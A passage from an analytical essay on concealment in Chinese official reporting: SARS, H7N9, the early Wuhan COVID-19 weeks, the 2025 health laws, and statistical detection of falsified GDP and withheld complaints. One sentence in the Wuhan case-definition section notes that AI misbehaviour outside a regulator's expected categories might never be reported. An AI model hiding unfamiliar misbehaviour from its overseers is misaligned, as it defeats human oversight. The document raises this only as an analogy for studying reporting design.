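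Divided authority explains part of that failure. Of Beijing's 175 hospitals, 16 belonged to the army, which ran its own health system and withheld its SARS figures from the ministry until mid-April. The official count of 37 left out suspected cases and patients in military hospitals. The city could therefore have reported far too few cases without falsifying any, although moving patients away from inspectors was clearly deliberate.

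The ministry also lacked the power to make local governments cooperate. Provincial-level governments, including Beijing's, controlled the staff and budgets of their own health bureaus, much as cities once controlled their environmental bureaus. The city of Beijing refused the ministry's help, and the two had no joint SARS team until 17 April. Scientists also struggled to get virus samples. Only the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) could legally hold them, so researchers from other state bodies returned from Guangdong with none. Even China CDC had to negotiate with local centres. On 18 February, after examining only two samples, its chief virologist wrongly announced that the cause was chlamydia, a bacterium.

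Some of the delay was nobody's fault, because the disease was new and there was no test for it at first. Canada also struggled to contain it. Huang thinks officials anywhere would have felt torn between public health and the economy. The difference he sees is that citizens' groups in a democracy can expose a false report, while Chinese officials answered only to the level above them, which often had no other source of information.

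### Once the centre gave the order

The cabinet meeting of 2 April had little effect on lower officials. On 17 April, the Politburo Standing Committee warned against covering up cases and demanded accurate and prompt reports. Every province now had to report each day's cases by noon the next day, and local leaders became accountable for SARS in their area. Inspectors went to 26 provinces to search records for hidden cases. By early May, the state had dismissed or penalised more than 120 officials for a slack response, and by the end of the month the estimated total was close to 1,000.

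The rest of the response was just as forceful. Beijing opened a new 1,000-bed SARS hospital on 1 May and had quarantined 18,000 people by 7 May. The central government set aside 2 billion yuan, local governments added 7 billion, and SARS patients received free treatment. In Guangdong, officials mobilised 80 million people to clean houses and streets. WHO lifted its advice against travel to Beijing on 24 June, and the last two patients left hospital on 16 August.

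The speed of this turnaround suggests that a lack of orders from the top had held officials back before April more than a lack of means. But the pressure also led officials to overreact, because doing too much was safer than looking soft. Until June, Shanghai quarantined visitors from badly affected regions for ten days even if they had no symptoms.

The leadership demanded honest reports from officials but still restricted what the public could learn and say. Emergency regulations issued in May 2003 required officials to report outbreaks to the state promptly and truthfully but gave citizens no matching right to information. Police investigated 107 cases of people spreading SARS "rumours" by phone or online. In April, the official news agency fired two editors for publishing a document about SARS. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China concludes that the reforms aimed to improve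 the flow of information to the central authorities while keeping control of what the press could print. Jiang was not punished at the time, and state media acknowledged his role about six weeks after his letter. Reformers wanted to change the state secrets law to protect people who disclosed accurate health information from prosecution, but deLisle reports that they had not succeeded by 2004.

### Direct reporting by hospitals

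The state made a more lasting change to the way hospitals report disease. From the 1950s to the mid-1980s, counties mailed monthly case totals to the ministry through the city and provincial health agencies, a process that took 30 to 40 days, according to *Human Rabies in China, 1960-2014*. Some areas later sent the figures by computer, but until the end of 2003 the figures still had to pass through every level. Early in the SARS outbreak, a detected case took eight or nine days to be reported.

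On 24 April 2003, the ministry told local disease-control centres to enter their SARS numbers on a secure website every day, and a month later it extended the requirement to hospitals. A nationwide version for all notifiable diseases followed in 2004. Building it cost the central government 250 million yuan and local governments 480 million.

A doctor who diagnoses a notifiable disease must now report it, and the hospital or clinic enters each case online with the patient's age, sex, occupation and location. The county disease-control centre checks the record, but the national centre can see it without waiting for the county, city or province to pass it on. Hospitals and disease-control centres can also download reports on the national situation. *Epidemiological features and trends in the mortality rates*, a study that uses the system's data, gives the time limits as two hours after diagnosis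 for SARS and the most dangerous diseases, and 24 hours for most others.

This direct reporting changes what an official must do to hide an outbreak. Under the old system, anyone who handled the monthly total could lower it. Now an official has to stop doctors from entering cases or get them to record a different diagnosis. That is harder to do quietly, though still possible where hospital managers depend on the local government.

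Li and colleagues report that the average time for a case report to reach the centre from a county-level health facility fell from 29 days to one. By April 2014, the network included 98 percent of health facilities at county level and above and 94 percent of those in townships. The National Bureau of Asian Research, an American research institute, reports a smaller, tenfold gain in speed and a 33 percent rise in the number of complete reports.

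These figures show that honest reports travel faster, and much of the old delay had nothing to do with dishonesty. If a county sends its totals once a month, a case waits about two weeks on average before anyone forwards it. A measure of speed also leaves out cases that nobody files. The rise in complete reports is better evidence that the system uncovered missing information, but a new infectious disease law came in at about the same time. Wang and colleagues credit the law and the system together with reducing under-reporting. They add that hospitals had previously failed to take reporting seriously, which is a more ordinary problem than concealment. Several of them worked for the ministry or China CDC, both of which had reason to present the system favourably.

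Because a list of notifiable diseases cannot include one that nobody has seen before, the ministry added a category for pneumonia of unknown cause. Hospitals must report these cases within 24 hours once a patient meets set criteria. In 2005 and 2006, they reported 236, of which 21 proved to be H5N1 bird flu. Most of the 21 had no link to a known outbreak in birds, so doctors might otherwise have missed them. But on average, hospitals reported these cases 9.5 days after the first symptoms, and confirmation took another ten days. The total of 236 is also very small for a country of 1.3 billion people, which suggests that many doctors never used the category. The system relies on doctors to decide that a case is unusual enough to report, and it failed to give the central authorities prompt warning of COVID-19 in Wuhan in late 2019.

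### H7N9 influenza in 2013

The new arrangements worked much better in 2013. On 26 February, doctors in Shanghai alerted the city's disease-control centre to three cases of severe pneumonia in one family. Within about four weeks, China CDC identified a new bird flu strain, H7N9. On 31 March, China notified WHO of three human infections and published the virus's genetic sequences, as Vong, O’Leary and Feng (2014) recount in *Early response to the emergence of influenza A(H7N9) virus in humans*. By 3 April, the government had issued new guidelines for hospitals and set up a task force of 16 ministries. Shanghai's mayor closed the city's live poultry markets on 6 April. A senior WHO official, Keiji Fukuda, called the response "exemplary" in WHO's *International H7N9 assessment team completes mission to China* (2013).

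Notification of H7N9 in 2013 came just under five weeks after the first local alarm, only moderately faster than the roughly eight weeks for SARS. The larger difference was in what China disclosed and how early. It announced H7N9 after three known infections, compared with more than 300 for SARS. Scientists took about five months to identify the SARS virus, whereas foreign laboratories had the H7N9 genetic data at once. Official websites then reported new cases promptly.

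Disclosure was still incomplete. China CDC did not publish its early risk assessments, and Vong and colleagues mention an initial delay in sharing the details needed to judge whether the virus could spread between people. Two of the three worked for WHO in China and the third for China CDC, so they were partly assessing their own institutions.

It is also hard to say how much the reporting system contributed. Chinese laboratories had improved greatly since 2003, and international health rules agreed in 2005 had set up a common framework for sharing information about outbreaks. H7N9 was also easier to be open about because it did not spread steadily from person to person. It had caused 139 confirmed infections and 45 deaths by early November 2013, but local leaders never had to report a fast-growing epidemic like the one Beijing's city government hid in 2003.

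## The first weeks of COVID-19 in Wuhan

The direct reporting system's hardest test came in Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province, a city of more than 10 million people. A doctor there warned of an unusual pneumonia on 27 December 2019. The government did not tell the public that the disease spread from person to person until 20 January 2020, 24 days later. In between, hospitals, the police and health officials at city, provincial and national level all withheld information, though not all for the same reasons.

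The fullest account is *Wuhan* (2024) by Dali Yang, a political scientist at the University of Chicago. Yang saved Chinese documents and posts as they appeared because such material often disappears. In *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak*, Huang compares the events with the SARS cover-up of 2003.

### The first alarms and the unused network

Zhang Jixian, a respiratory doctor at a provincial hospital in Wuhan, reported three patients with unexplained pneumonia to the hospital on 27 December. The hospital told the district disease-control centre, and the city's centre arranged tests the same day. On 29 December, the hospital reported four more patients, all linked to the Huanan seafood market. These dates come from an inquiry by the National Supervisory Commission, the state's anti-corruption body, which Xinhua (2020) published in full.

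Seven cases should have alerted Beijing automatically. The direct reporting system starts a check by China CDC once it holds more than five cases of unexplained pneumonia from one area, according to *For Whom the Warning System Tolls* (Liu, 2021), an essay by a social scientist living in Wuhan. But nobody had entered the cases. China CDC's director, Gao Fu, learned of the outbreak from social media on 30 December, according to Yang in the interview *Dali Yang* (Peaple, 2024).

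*Centralization vs Decentralization in Covid-19 Responses* (Lv, Luo and Duckett, 2022) explains how cases could go unreported in the online system. Doctors had no access to it and had to go through their hospital's public health department. Wuhan's hospitals telephoned the local disease-control centre instead of reporting online. National standards required an online report within two hours but were not legally binding. The law punished concealment but did not require anyone to use the online system, so a hospital that telephoned could believe it had done its duty. There is no direct evidence of why the hospitals chose the telephone, and no need to assume a bad motive, since Zhang's report brought investigators within a day.

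The city then took control of the reports. At 15:10 on 30 December, the Wuhan health commission told hospitals in an urgent notice to email it their recent cases by 16:00. In early January, hospitals needed approval from the city and then the province before they could enter a confirmed case in the national system. Doctors at Wuhan Central Hospital recalled that instructions to report cautiously turned into "trying not to report at all".

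In December, the failure to use the network caused a delay of only a few days. The National Health Commission, the successor to the health ministry, sent experts to Wuhan on 31 December, and China shared information with WHO on 3 January, a week after Zhang's first report. The much-praised response to H7N9 bird flu in 2013 had taken almost five weeks to reach that point. Beijing therefore knew about the outbreak early, but for nearly three more weeks it did not know, or did not accept, that people were infecting each other.

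### Li Wenliang

In its second notice of 30 December, issued at 18:50, the city told hospitals that nobody could release information about treatment without approval. Someone had already leaked the first notice online, 12 minutes after the commission issued it.

The same day, Ai Fen, the head of Wuhan Central Hospital's emergency department, circled the words "SARS coronavirus" on a patient's laboratory report and sent it to colleagues. It reached Li Wenliang, an ophthalmologist at the hospital, who told a chat group of former classmates at 17:43 that there were seven confirmed cases of SARS from the market. An hour later, Li corrected himself, saying it was a coronavirus whose type was still unknown. He asked the group to warn their families but not to pass the news on. Screenshots of his messages spread widely anyway.

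The hospital questioned Li the next morning and asked for a written account. Early that afternoon, the city announced 27 cases of viral pneumonia and said it had found no clear human-to-human transmission and no infected medical staff. On 3 January, the police called Li in and drew up a written reprimand, which Li signed. The officer who conducted the interview also signed for a colleague who had not taken part. According to Huang, police reports suggest that the police disciplined a total of eight people, all health workers, for spreading false information.

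The inquiry states that the police were following the city's plan for handling the outbreak and relied on the city's announcement of 31 December. They therefore punished Li for contradicting an official statement that turned out to be wrong. It is less certain why the city wanted such messages stopped, but the motive may have been social stability, which is a veto goal for local leaders. Liu recounts a Chinese magazine's report that the hospital's Party secretary called Ai "the criminal who affects the stability and unity of Wuhan". The accusation closely fits that motive, but it came from one hospital's management and not from the city government.

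The reprimands deprived the public of a warning, though they did not hide the outbreak from Beijing, whose experts were already in Wuhan. They showed other doctors that they could also be reprimanded. Yang thinks just hearing of a SARS-like virus would have led people to take precautions, because they remembered the 2003 epidemic. Officials avoided the word "SARS" so carefully that Yang describes it as almost a taboo.

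### Orders to the laboratories

Laboratories identified the virus quickly. Zhongnan Hospital, another large hospital in Wuhan, sent samples for genetic sequencing on 1 January. The results came back the next day and pointed to a new coronavirus about 80 percent similar to the SARS virus. The hospital told the local health authorities. On 5 January, a Shanghai laboratory found the same kind of virus and informed the central authorities.

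Provincial and national health officials both restricted this work. A company had sequenced the virus, and on 1 January an official at the Hubei health commission told it to stop testing, destroy its samples and keep the results secret. Huang calls the order puzzling, and the official's reason is still unknown. Two days later, the National Health Commission ordered laboratories throughout China to hand their samples to designated institutions or destroy them.

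The national order was officially a rule on managing biological samples. Safety may have been part of the reason for it, since laboratories that are not equipped to handle a dangerous new virus should not keep samples of it, but safety does not require keeping results secret. The Shanghai laboratory published the first genome on 11 January, and the authorities closed the laboratory for "rectification" the next day. The timing suggests punishment, although no document has confirmed this.

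### A definition that left out the evidence

The most damaging decision may have been a technical one, the definition of a case. Local investigators saw that most of the early patients had a connection to the Huanan market, and they counted only patients with such a connection as cases. This excluded patients who had identical symptoms but no link to the market.

This rule excluded the best evidence of human-to-human transmission. Zhang's first three patients belonged to one family, and none of them had been to the market. If the virus came only from the animals there, new infections should have stopped after the city closed the market on 1 January. They continued, but the definition left out the new patients, so the official figures could not show that the virus was spreading any other way.

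Some evidence suggests an honest mistake. SARS had jumped from animals to people, and the experts assumed that a virus that had just made that jump would not spread easily between humans. It was also flu season, and Yang told Peaple that some leading experts feared a broader case definition would produce too many suspected cases to test. A narrow definition also made the outbreak look more controllable.

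Lv and colleagues put more of the blame on the city. They write that the Wuhan health commission changed the national experts' diagnostic protocol by making exposure to the market a necessary condition. The two accounts are compatible if local officials turned the experts' working assumption into a strict rule. It is still unclear whether those officials wanted a low count or simply trusted that assumption. Similarly, if a regulator asks AI developers to report only the kinds of misbehaviour it already expects, an unfamiliar kind may never appear in the reports, even if the developers are honest.

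### Two weeks of political meetings

Every January, provinces and cities hold their "two sessions", meetings of the local legislature and an advisory body at which leaders present their achievements. Wuhan's ran from 6 to 10 January and Hubei's from 11 to 17. The Wuhan health commission published nothing about the outbreak during the city's sessions and reported no new cases during the province's.

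Liu describes a dispute on the evening of 10 January, as recalled by a Wuhan doctor who was there. The city had 41 laboratory-confirmed cases and more than 100 suspected ones. Experts from Beijing wanted to announce both figures. The next day, the city announced only the 41, fewer than the 59 cases it had reported on 5 January, and said there had been no new cases since 3 January. Researchers at Imperial College London later estimated that 1,723 people in Wuhan had symptoms by 12 January.

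Reports to Beijing also stopped. The Chinese magazine Caixin found that on 9 January provincial officials deleted two cases that Zhongnan Hospital had entered in the system. On 12 January, the province ruled that a hospital could report a case only after city and provincial experts had confirmed it and the provincial health commission had approved it. Huang, citing China CDC officials, writes that Wuhan reported some cases through the system between 3 and 10 January. *A professor's unique position helps him unravel the early days* (Steimer 2024), a University of Chicago article about Yang's research, says that none reached Beijing. China CDC ran the system, so it had reason to claim that the system had worked for at least a while. According to Huang, it then stopped functioning until 24 January.

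Hospitals hid infections among their own staff. After two workers at one Wuhan hospital caught the virus, its managers stressed at a meeting that the news must stay out of the media. On 11 January, the city still claimed that no medical workers had caught the disease, although a later paper by disease-control experts counted seven by that date. A hospital has its own reasons to hide such infections, because they suggest poor protection and frighten patients away.

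No order to suppress cases for the sake of the meetings has come to light. The motive is inferred from the timing, which the arrival of test kits could also explain. Kits became available in Hubei on 16 January, a day before the provincial sessions ended, and the official count began to rise on 18 January. Some of the increase must have come from the kits, but a shortage of kits cannot explain why the city stopped publishing bulletins, why it left out suspected cases or, above all, why the province deleted cases that a hospital had already reported. Yang thinks there may have been no explicit instruction, because everyone understood that January was a bad time to report bad news.

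### From the banquet to the lockdown

A second team of national experts arrived on 8 January to find out whether the virus spread between people. Local officials did not tell them about the infected health workers. One member later complained anonymously to the magazine Caijing that hospitals and officials had refused to cooperate fully. When the experts asked for truthful reports, local health leaders replied, "Do you suspect that I am concealing the report?" The team, whose head caught the virus in Wuhan, concluded that there was no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission.

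On 13 January, Thailand found an infected traveller from Wuhan who had never visited the Huanan market. The next day, the head of the National Health Commission, Ma Xiaowei, warned provincial health officials by teleconference that the disease was much more likely to spread, though he still treated human transmission as a matter to watch. According to Lv and colleagues, on 15 January Ma also suggested limiting travel and mass gatherings. Officials did not convey this urgency to the public.

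Wuhan did not follow the advice. It handed out free tickets to tourist attractions for the Spring Festival, and on 18 January some 40,000 families in the Baibuting neighbourhood shared food at an annual banquet. The mayor later said the city had let the banquet go ahead because it believed the virus had only a limited ability to spread between people. Lv and colleagues suspect it went ahead because Baibuting was a national model community whose banquet served as a showcase for social stability. Both explanations could be true. The city had kept evidence of transmission from the experts, so it could hardly blame them for underestimating the risk, but the officials who approved the banquet may not have known what hospital staff knew.

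The news finally reached Beijing from outside Hubei. Doctors at a hospital in Shenzhen, near Hong Kong, found the virus in a family that included someone who had not been to Wuhan. On 17 January, Yuen Kwok-yung, a Hong Kong professor, emailed China CDC to warn that the virus spread between people. The National Health Commission sent Yuen to Wuhan with a new team led by Zhong Nanshan, a doctor famous for his work on SARS. On 19 January, local doctors gave the team rehearsed answers, but Zhong kept asking and learned that one patient had infected 14 health workers at a hospital.

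The team met Ma in Beijing at midnight and briefed the cabinet the next day. On the evening of 20 January, Zhong told the country on television that the virus spread from person to person, and President Xi Jinping ordered an all-out effort to contain it. By the time the government closed off Wuhan on 23 January, about five million people had left.

### Local concealment, central decisions and expert error

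Huang believes that local leaders were more responsible for the COVID-19 cover-up than for the one in 2003. The Party removed Hubei officials in February but no senior national officials, whereas in 2003 it dismissed the health minister. This is weak evidence for Huang's view, because national leaders decide whom to dismiss and have little reason to choose one of their own. The deleted cases and the experts' complaints are much better evidence, because they show people in Hubei keeping information from the people Beijing had sent to collect it.

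The need for permission from above explains some of the public silence. Changhao (2025), in *April 2025*, a newsletter on China's legislature, points out that under the infectious disease law then in force, only national and provincial authorities could issue epidemic warnings or publish data. A general law on emergencies put local governments in charge of all but the most serious ones, including deciding whether to warn the public. A city leader could cite the first law as a reason to wait and ignore the second. Yet Wuhan published bulletins when it chose to. The restrictions applied to public announcements, so they cannot excuse keeping cases from Beijing.

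Beijing's own decisions added to the silence. Its order of 3 January restricted laboratories nationwide, and it kept Ma's warning of 14 January internal for six days. It is less clear what Xi knew. The Politburo Standing Committee met on 7 January, and Xi later said the meeting had included instructions on the outbreak, though the official report at the time did not mention them. Drawing on leaked information, Huang believes Xi asked for measures that would not spoil the mood before the Spring Festival. If so, local officials who kept quiet may have thought they were obeying him.

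Lv and colleagues also consider whether Beijing ordered a cover-up because the virus had escaped from a Wuhan laboratory. They think this unlikely, since officials who knew of a leak would not have closed the Huanan market so quickly or built their case definition around it. This is evidence against a secret order to hide a leak, but it does not rule out a vaguer signal from Beijing to avoid alarm.

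Experts also made mistakes of their own. Yang argues that China CDC's epidemiologists focused too narrowly on the market and waited for proof when they should have looked for it. But they thought transmission was limited partly because officials had not told them about infected staff, and the officials could then cite that conclusion as a reason to do nothing.

In a review of Yang's *Wuhan*, Cheng (2026) highlights the book's idea of an "organizational climate of silence", in which people who fear scrutiny hesitate to pass on bad news, so mistaken beliefs go unchallenged. In another review, Ran asks why authority over health emergencies was still so fragmented after years of centralisation under Xi. Ran raises the possibility that policymakers prefer fragmentation because it obscures who is to blame. On 19 January, the Hubei authorities and the National Health Commission each praised their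 own work while pointing out that the other was in charge.

On balance, local concealment best explains why Beijing did not receive accurate reports in January, and expert error best explains the case definition. The central government bears much of the responsibility for what the public did not hear after 14 January. A career motive for the local concealment is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Lv and colleagues infer it from the target system, and local leaders could have feared panic or economic damage for reasons unrelated to their careers.

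Huang's comparison with SARS also shows how much the response had improved. Scientists identified the virus in less than two weeks, compared with months in 2003, and the government reversed course within weeks. In both outbreaks, however, the truth emerged because a few doctors with unusual standing bypassed the normal channels. In 2003, a retired army surgeon's letter reached the foreign press. In 2020, Yuen and Zhong had direct access to the national authorities, which made the correction faster, but it still depended on whether someone with that standing happened to find out.

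### Dismissals and the inquiry into Li's treatment

In February 2020, the Party removed its secretaries for Hubei and Wuhan and the two leaders of the provincial health commission. Wuhan's secretary, Ma Guoqiang, had already said publicly that he felt guilty and ashamed for not acting earlier.

Li died of COVID-19 on 7 February, and the news set off widespread public grief and anger. The National Supervisory Commission announced an inquiry the same day. Its report, published on 19 March, found that Li had passed on unverified and partly inaccurate information but had not meant to disturb public order. It called the reprimand improper and the police procedure irregular. The Wuhan police withdrew the reprimand and apologised to Li's family. According to Taiwan News, a deputy police chief received a demerit, and the officer who had reprimanded Li received an admonition.

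The inquiry left other officials' slow response to later investigations and did not examine who had decided that the police should pursue people for such messages. It also insisted that Li was a loyal Party member whom "hostile forces" had portrayed as an opponent of the system. China Media Project's *Reclaiming Doctor Li* (2020) read this as a claim that Li belonged to the Party and that nobody could use his case against it.

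### The 2025 health laws

The legal response took five years. In an official explanation of the draft infectious disease law, the head of the national disease-control administration told legislators that the pandemic had exposed weaknesses in monitoring and early warning (Wang, 2023). The revised law took effect on 1 September 2025, and a new law on public health emergencies followed on 1 November.

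Both laws require hospitals and their staff to report online within two hours. Under the infectious disease law, the deadline covers new diseases and sudden outbreaks of unknown origin. Under the *Public Health Emergency Response Law* (2025), it covers any actual or possible emergency, and a hospital may now telephone or fax only if it cannot report online. Two hours was already the standard in 2019, but it is now a legal duty.

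Health departments that receive a confirmed report must inform their own government, the next level up and the national authorities at the same time. A county government may skip a level when necessary. Both laws forbid anyone to interfere with reporting, a ban that would cover the provincial deletions of January 2020. Under the emergency law, a hospital that conceals a case or interferes with a report can be fined up to 100,000 yuan and, in serious cases, lose its licence. Local officials who do so face discipline from their superiors.

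People who raise a mistaken alarm also have some protection. Under the emergency law, they bear no legal liability if an investigation finds that what they reported was not an emergency, and Changhao describes a similar safe harbour in the infectious disease law. The emergency law's clause does not require good faith, but a separate article fines individuals up to 1,000 yuan for deliberately fabricating or spreading false information. Beijing's city government had already adopted a comparable rule in 2020, which protects false reports unless they are malicious.

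The protection might not have helped Li, because it applies to reports made to the authorities and Li wrote to former classmates. Li could have argued that the message was not deliberately false, but the police made the first judgement on that in 2020 and got it wrong. The protection might not have helped Ai either, because it removes legal liability, while Ai's punishment was a reprimand from the hospital's own Party officials. A doctor in Ai's position who reported through the official system could call such a reprimand illegal interference, but would have to make that complaint to local authorities.

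The laws also leave local governments in charge. The emergency law makes counties responsible for emergencies on their territory and lets local governments at county level or above decide whether to issue a warning. Changhao notes that the infectious disease law now lets them publish data and warnings that once required a higher authority. This removes an excuse for silence, but it also gives more power over information to the officials with the most to lose from bad news. Lv and colleagues had instead recommended giving the national health hierarchy binding authority over disease reporting, and warned that even this might fail as long as local leaders control careers. The national disease-control administration's surveillance measures (2025) give Beijing more control in one respect, because provinces must submit their monitoring plans for its approval.

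Automatic data collection may do more. Xinhua's *China adopts new law to enhance public health emergency response capacity* (2025) quotes Wang Yue, a Peking University professor who expects the new system to combine hospital records with pharmacy sales and customs quarantine data. An unusual rise in pneumonia could then appear in the data before any hospital manager decided whether to report it. Yang doubts that technology will be enough. The direct reporting system was itself a technical response to the SARS cover-up, and local officials got around it.

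### What two outbreaks can show

Case studies are good at revealing how people hide information. Only detailed reconstructions of Wuhan showed that hospitals telephoned instead of using the network and that a case definition could conceal an epidemic. But case studies are much worse at showing how often such things happen.

Researchers know about SARS and COVID-19 because both cover-ups failed. The viruses spread abroad, where Chinese officials could not control the figures. If a county hid an outbreak and it died out, it would not appear in the literature. Successful early reports are also easy to miss, because a small outbreak contained early attracts few journalists. H7N9 is an exception, and Liu notes that the reporting system had helped to detect bird flu before it failed in Wuhan. Because both kinds of case are easy to miss, it isn't clear whether the famous failures make concealment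 look more or less common than it is.

Hindsight also makes motives look clearer. Because readers know that the virus caused a pandemic, a decision to wait looks like a cover-up, but on 5 January it might have looked like reasonable caution about a few dozen cases linked to one market. The accounts by Huang, Liu, and Lv and colleagues all rely on reporting by Caixin or Caijing, so their agreement on a detail is not always independent confirmation.

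The largest uncertainty is the role of the political system. Yang believes that open media and free discussion would have given China a real chance of containing the outbreak early. Huang cites a study which estimated that decisive measures two weeks earlier would have cut China's cases by 86 percent, but that estimate doesn't show whether a different government would have acted earlier. Huang and Yang both accept that Western governments were also tempted to play down the risk, although Huang regards China's systematic suppression of information as fundamentally different.

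Ran asks whether Wuhan supports the common claim that democracies handle epidemics better. Two outbreaks in one country cannot settle that question, because there is no democratic China to compare them with, and the outbreaks differed in virus, technology and leadership as well as in reporting rules. A comparison within China would at least hold the national system constant. It would need many local governments with different incentives, and an independent measure of what happened to check their reports against.

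## Statistical studies of falsified figures and withheld complaints

Researchers can detect distorted reports by comparing them with a second record of the same events, such as leaked emails, electricity meters or tax receipts. Several studies have done this for Chinese cities and provinces, which share a national system but differ in their leaders, connections and targets. These studies give a better idea of how common distortion is than the SARS or Wuhan cases do, although each method detects only some kinds of it.

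### Complaints the province never received

Pan and Chen studied upward reporting using the leaked email archive of a propaganda department in a city in central China. The department watched social media for complaints about local government and summarised them in monitoring reports. The archive held 2,768 emails from 2012 to 2014, according to Stanford News' *Stanford study offers a glimpse into shortcomings in China’s anti-corruption drive*. Pan and Chen worked with 643 monitoring reports and 3,423 online complaints from those years.

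The emails show both what the department told officials inside the city and what it sent to the province. Pan and Chen could therefore check whether the department had reported each complaint it knew about to the province. They then compared the reported and withheld complaints by subject, tone and the people accused.

About 28 percent of the complaints alleged wrongdoing by officials, such as embezzlement or violence. The department was less likely to pass these on than complaints about issues such as pollution or education policy. It was also 11 percent less likely to pass on complaints about counties with ties to the city's top leaders through a shared workplace or birthplace. It was 51 percent more likely to pass on the most positive posts.

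Pan and Chen found that who was accused affected whether a department withheld a complaint, even after they considered two innocent reasons for withholding it. Many corruption allegations are hearsay, and some complaints may be too minor to bother superiors with. The result for connected counties is the hardest to explain innocently, because an allegation doesn't become less credible when someone in the county comes from the same town as a city leader.

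The department mostly omitted complaints and seldom falsified them. Omission was safer because the posts were online, where a superior could have compared an altered version with the original. It is also easy to defend, because nobody can forward thousands of complaints in full. Whoever writes the summary has to choose which to include, and Pan told Stanford News that there are "many ways to justify" the choice. Omission affects the reporting threshold by lowering the expected penalty for concealment, since superiors who notice the gap may be unable to prove that anyone meant to hide something.

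The study covers only one city, chosen because its emails were leaked. The city may have told the province more by phone or in meetings, which the emails don't record. But the archive would not include complaints that the department ignored from the start, so the study could also understate how much was omitted.

### Growth figures and electricity

*Juking the Stats* (Wallace, 2014) checks for falsified figures by comparing the economic growth that Chinese provinces reported with their electricity use. Electricity use normally rises with gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, but attracts much less attention. Li Keqiang, who later became premier, was one of the senior officials who relied on electricity figures. In 2007, as Party secretary of Liaoning, he called GDP figures "for reference only".

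Wallace calculated the gap between each province's reported GDP growth and its growth in electricity use. Good figures help officials most around a change of leadership, when superiors are deciding whom to promote, so Wallace checked whether the gap widened in years when a province got a new governor or Party secretary.

It did, by about one percentage point. Wallace's estimates from annual data on 30 provinces between 2000 and 2009 range from 0.9 to 1.0 points, depending on which other factors he controlled for, and quarterly data gave 1.2 to 1.6 points. A difference of this size is enough to turn a middling growth rate of 10 percent into one of the highest in the country.

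The statistical evidence is fairly weak. Most of the annual estimates are significant only at the 10 percent level, meaning chance alone would produce a result this large up to one time in ten. The quarterly data measure electricity production, and provinces trade power with each other, so Wallace had to adjust for this trade.

Part of the gap could also be real. A leader who wants promotion might spend heavily on services, which add to output without using much electricity. The effect remained when Wallace allowed for the size of the service sector and for growth in construction. But Beijing doesn't replace leaders at random, and the years when leaders change may differ from other years in ways nobody has measured.

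National figures for electricity production and economic growth diverged more sharply during the financial crisis of 2008–09. In early 2009, electricity production was about 10 percent lower than a year before, while official growth had slowed only to 6.8 percent in the last quarter of 2008. Export factories use a lot of power, so some divergence was to be expected when foreign orders collapsed. Wallace accepts that one such episode cannot prove fraud.

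### Provinces that add up to more than the country

*A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that, from the mid-2000s, the provinces' published GDP figures added up to about 5 percent more than the national figure. The National Bureau of Statistics, which calculates the national figure, evidently did not believe the provincial ones. It had good reason not to, because local statistical offices were formally its branches, but local governments funded them and decided which of their staff to promote.

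All of the excess output was in industry. On the spending side, the provinces overstated investment (by about 13 percent of GDP in 2016), while their consumption figures matched the national ones. Officials had targets for growth and investment and little to gain from exaggerating consumption, so this pattern is better evidence of a motive than the 5 percent excess itself. Double counting of companies that operate in several provinces might explain some of the excess in industry, but it would not easily explain why the provincial figures summed to 4 to 6 percent less than the national one in the mid-1990s, before the Party made local economic performance part of officials' evaluations.

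Chen and colleagues then asked whether the bureau had lowered the provinces' figures enough. They used value-added tax receipts because a province must hand most of this tax to Beijing, and so loses money if it inflates the receipts. Official growth before adjusting for inflation averaged 11.5 percent a year from 2010 to 2016. When they used the tax receipts to re-estimate output in industry, construction and trade, average growth fell to about 9.7 percent, which put the overstatement at roughly 1.8 points a year. A second method, based on electricity, rail freight and foreign trade, put it at only about 0.6 points.

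David Dollar, who commented on the study when it came out, traced most of the disagreement to 2010 and 2011. China changed its tax exemptions for exporters around the time of the crisis, so weak tax receipts in those years did not necessarily mean weak output. For 2012–16, the two methods give 1.3 and 1.0 points, so about one point a year is the safest estimate.

The errors were also concentrated in the north-east and the interior, where both methods indicate that ten provinces overstated their GDP by at least 5 percent in 2015. The figures for the large coastal provinces of Guangdong, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Shandong looked accurate.

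The bureau corrected the national total but did not publish corrected figures for each province. Chen and colleagues suspect that it wanted to avoid confronting provincial leaders, the most powerful of whom sit on the Politburo and far outrank the bureau's head. Another commentator, Wei Xiong, added that the bureau may also be reluctant to publish national growth well below the leadership's announced target.

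Eswar Prasad, an economist who took part in the same discussion, recalled a senior Chinese official who distrusted the bureau's numbers and presented an alternative estimate to the cabinet. Two weeks later, the bureau wrote to tell the official that it was illegal for any other institution to collect data on GDP.

### Liaoning's admission

The governor of Liaoning, Li Keqiang's old province, confirmed these suspicions on 17 January 2017. Chen Qiufa told the provincial legislature that cities and counties had submitted false financial data from 2011 to 2014. They had overstated fiscal revenue by about 20 percent overall and doubled it in some counties, according to Caixin Global's *Finance Ministry Calls Liaoning Data Inflation ‘Severe Breach of National Law’* (2017). The state broadcaster CGTN reported that the practice peaked in 2014, when an estimated 24 percent of reported revenue may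 not have existed.

Chen said that the officials responsible had wanted to advance their careers, according to Fortune (2017). Chinese leaders rarely name the motive so plainly, but Chen had little to lose. He had headed the provincial government only since 2015. According to Caixin Global's *Liaoning Government Admits False Growth Data from 2011-14* (2017), many Liaoning officials, including a former provincial Party secretary, had fallen in a vote-rigging scandal the year before his statement. Xiong notes that such confessions also help new leaders get more money from Beijing, so they may exaggerate what their predecessors did.

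The National Audit Office had also described the falsification in a 2016 report, so the evidence does not depend on Chen's word alone. In December 2017 the office criticised cities and counties in Chongqing, Yunnan, Jilin and Hunan for inflating their revenue too, according to Caixin Global's *Officials Come Clean About Cooking the Books* (2018).

Wu (2017), in *Liaoning admits to falsifying data*, quotes the auditors' conclusion that the false figures had "misled the central government's judgment and decision-making" and affected residents through fiscal transfers. A province that appears richer than it is can expect smaller transfers.

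The Liaoning case also exposes a weakness in Chen and colleagues' method, which assumes that officials won't inflate tax receipts because doing so is expensive. Liaoning's officials apparently inflated them anyway. If other provinces did the same with value-added tax, the tax-based estimates would understate how much those provinces exaggerated their output.

### Death ceilings and the bunching test

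Researchers can use a numerical target to detect falsification even without a second record. Suppose officials in a province lose their chance of promotion if reported accident deaths exceed 100 in a year. Accidents depend partly on luck, so over many provinces and years, totals just below 100 should be about as common as totals just above it. A researcher might expect 20 reports of 96 to 100 deaths and 20 of 101 to 105.

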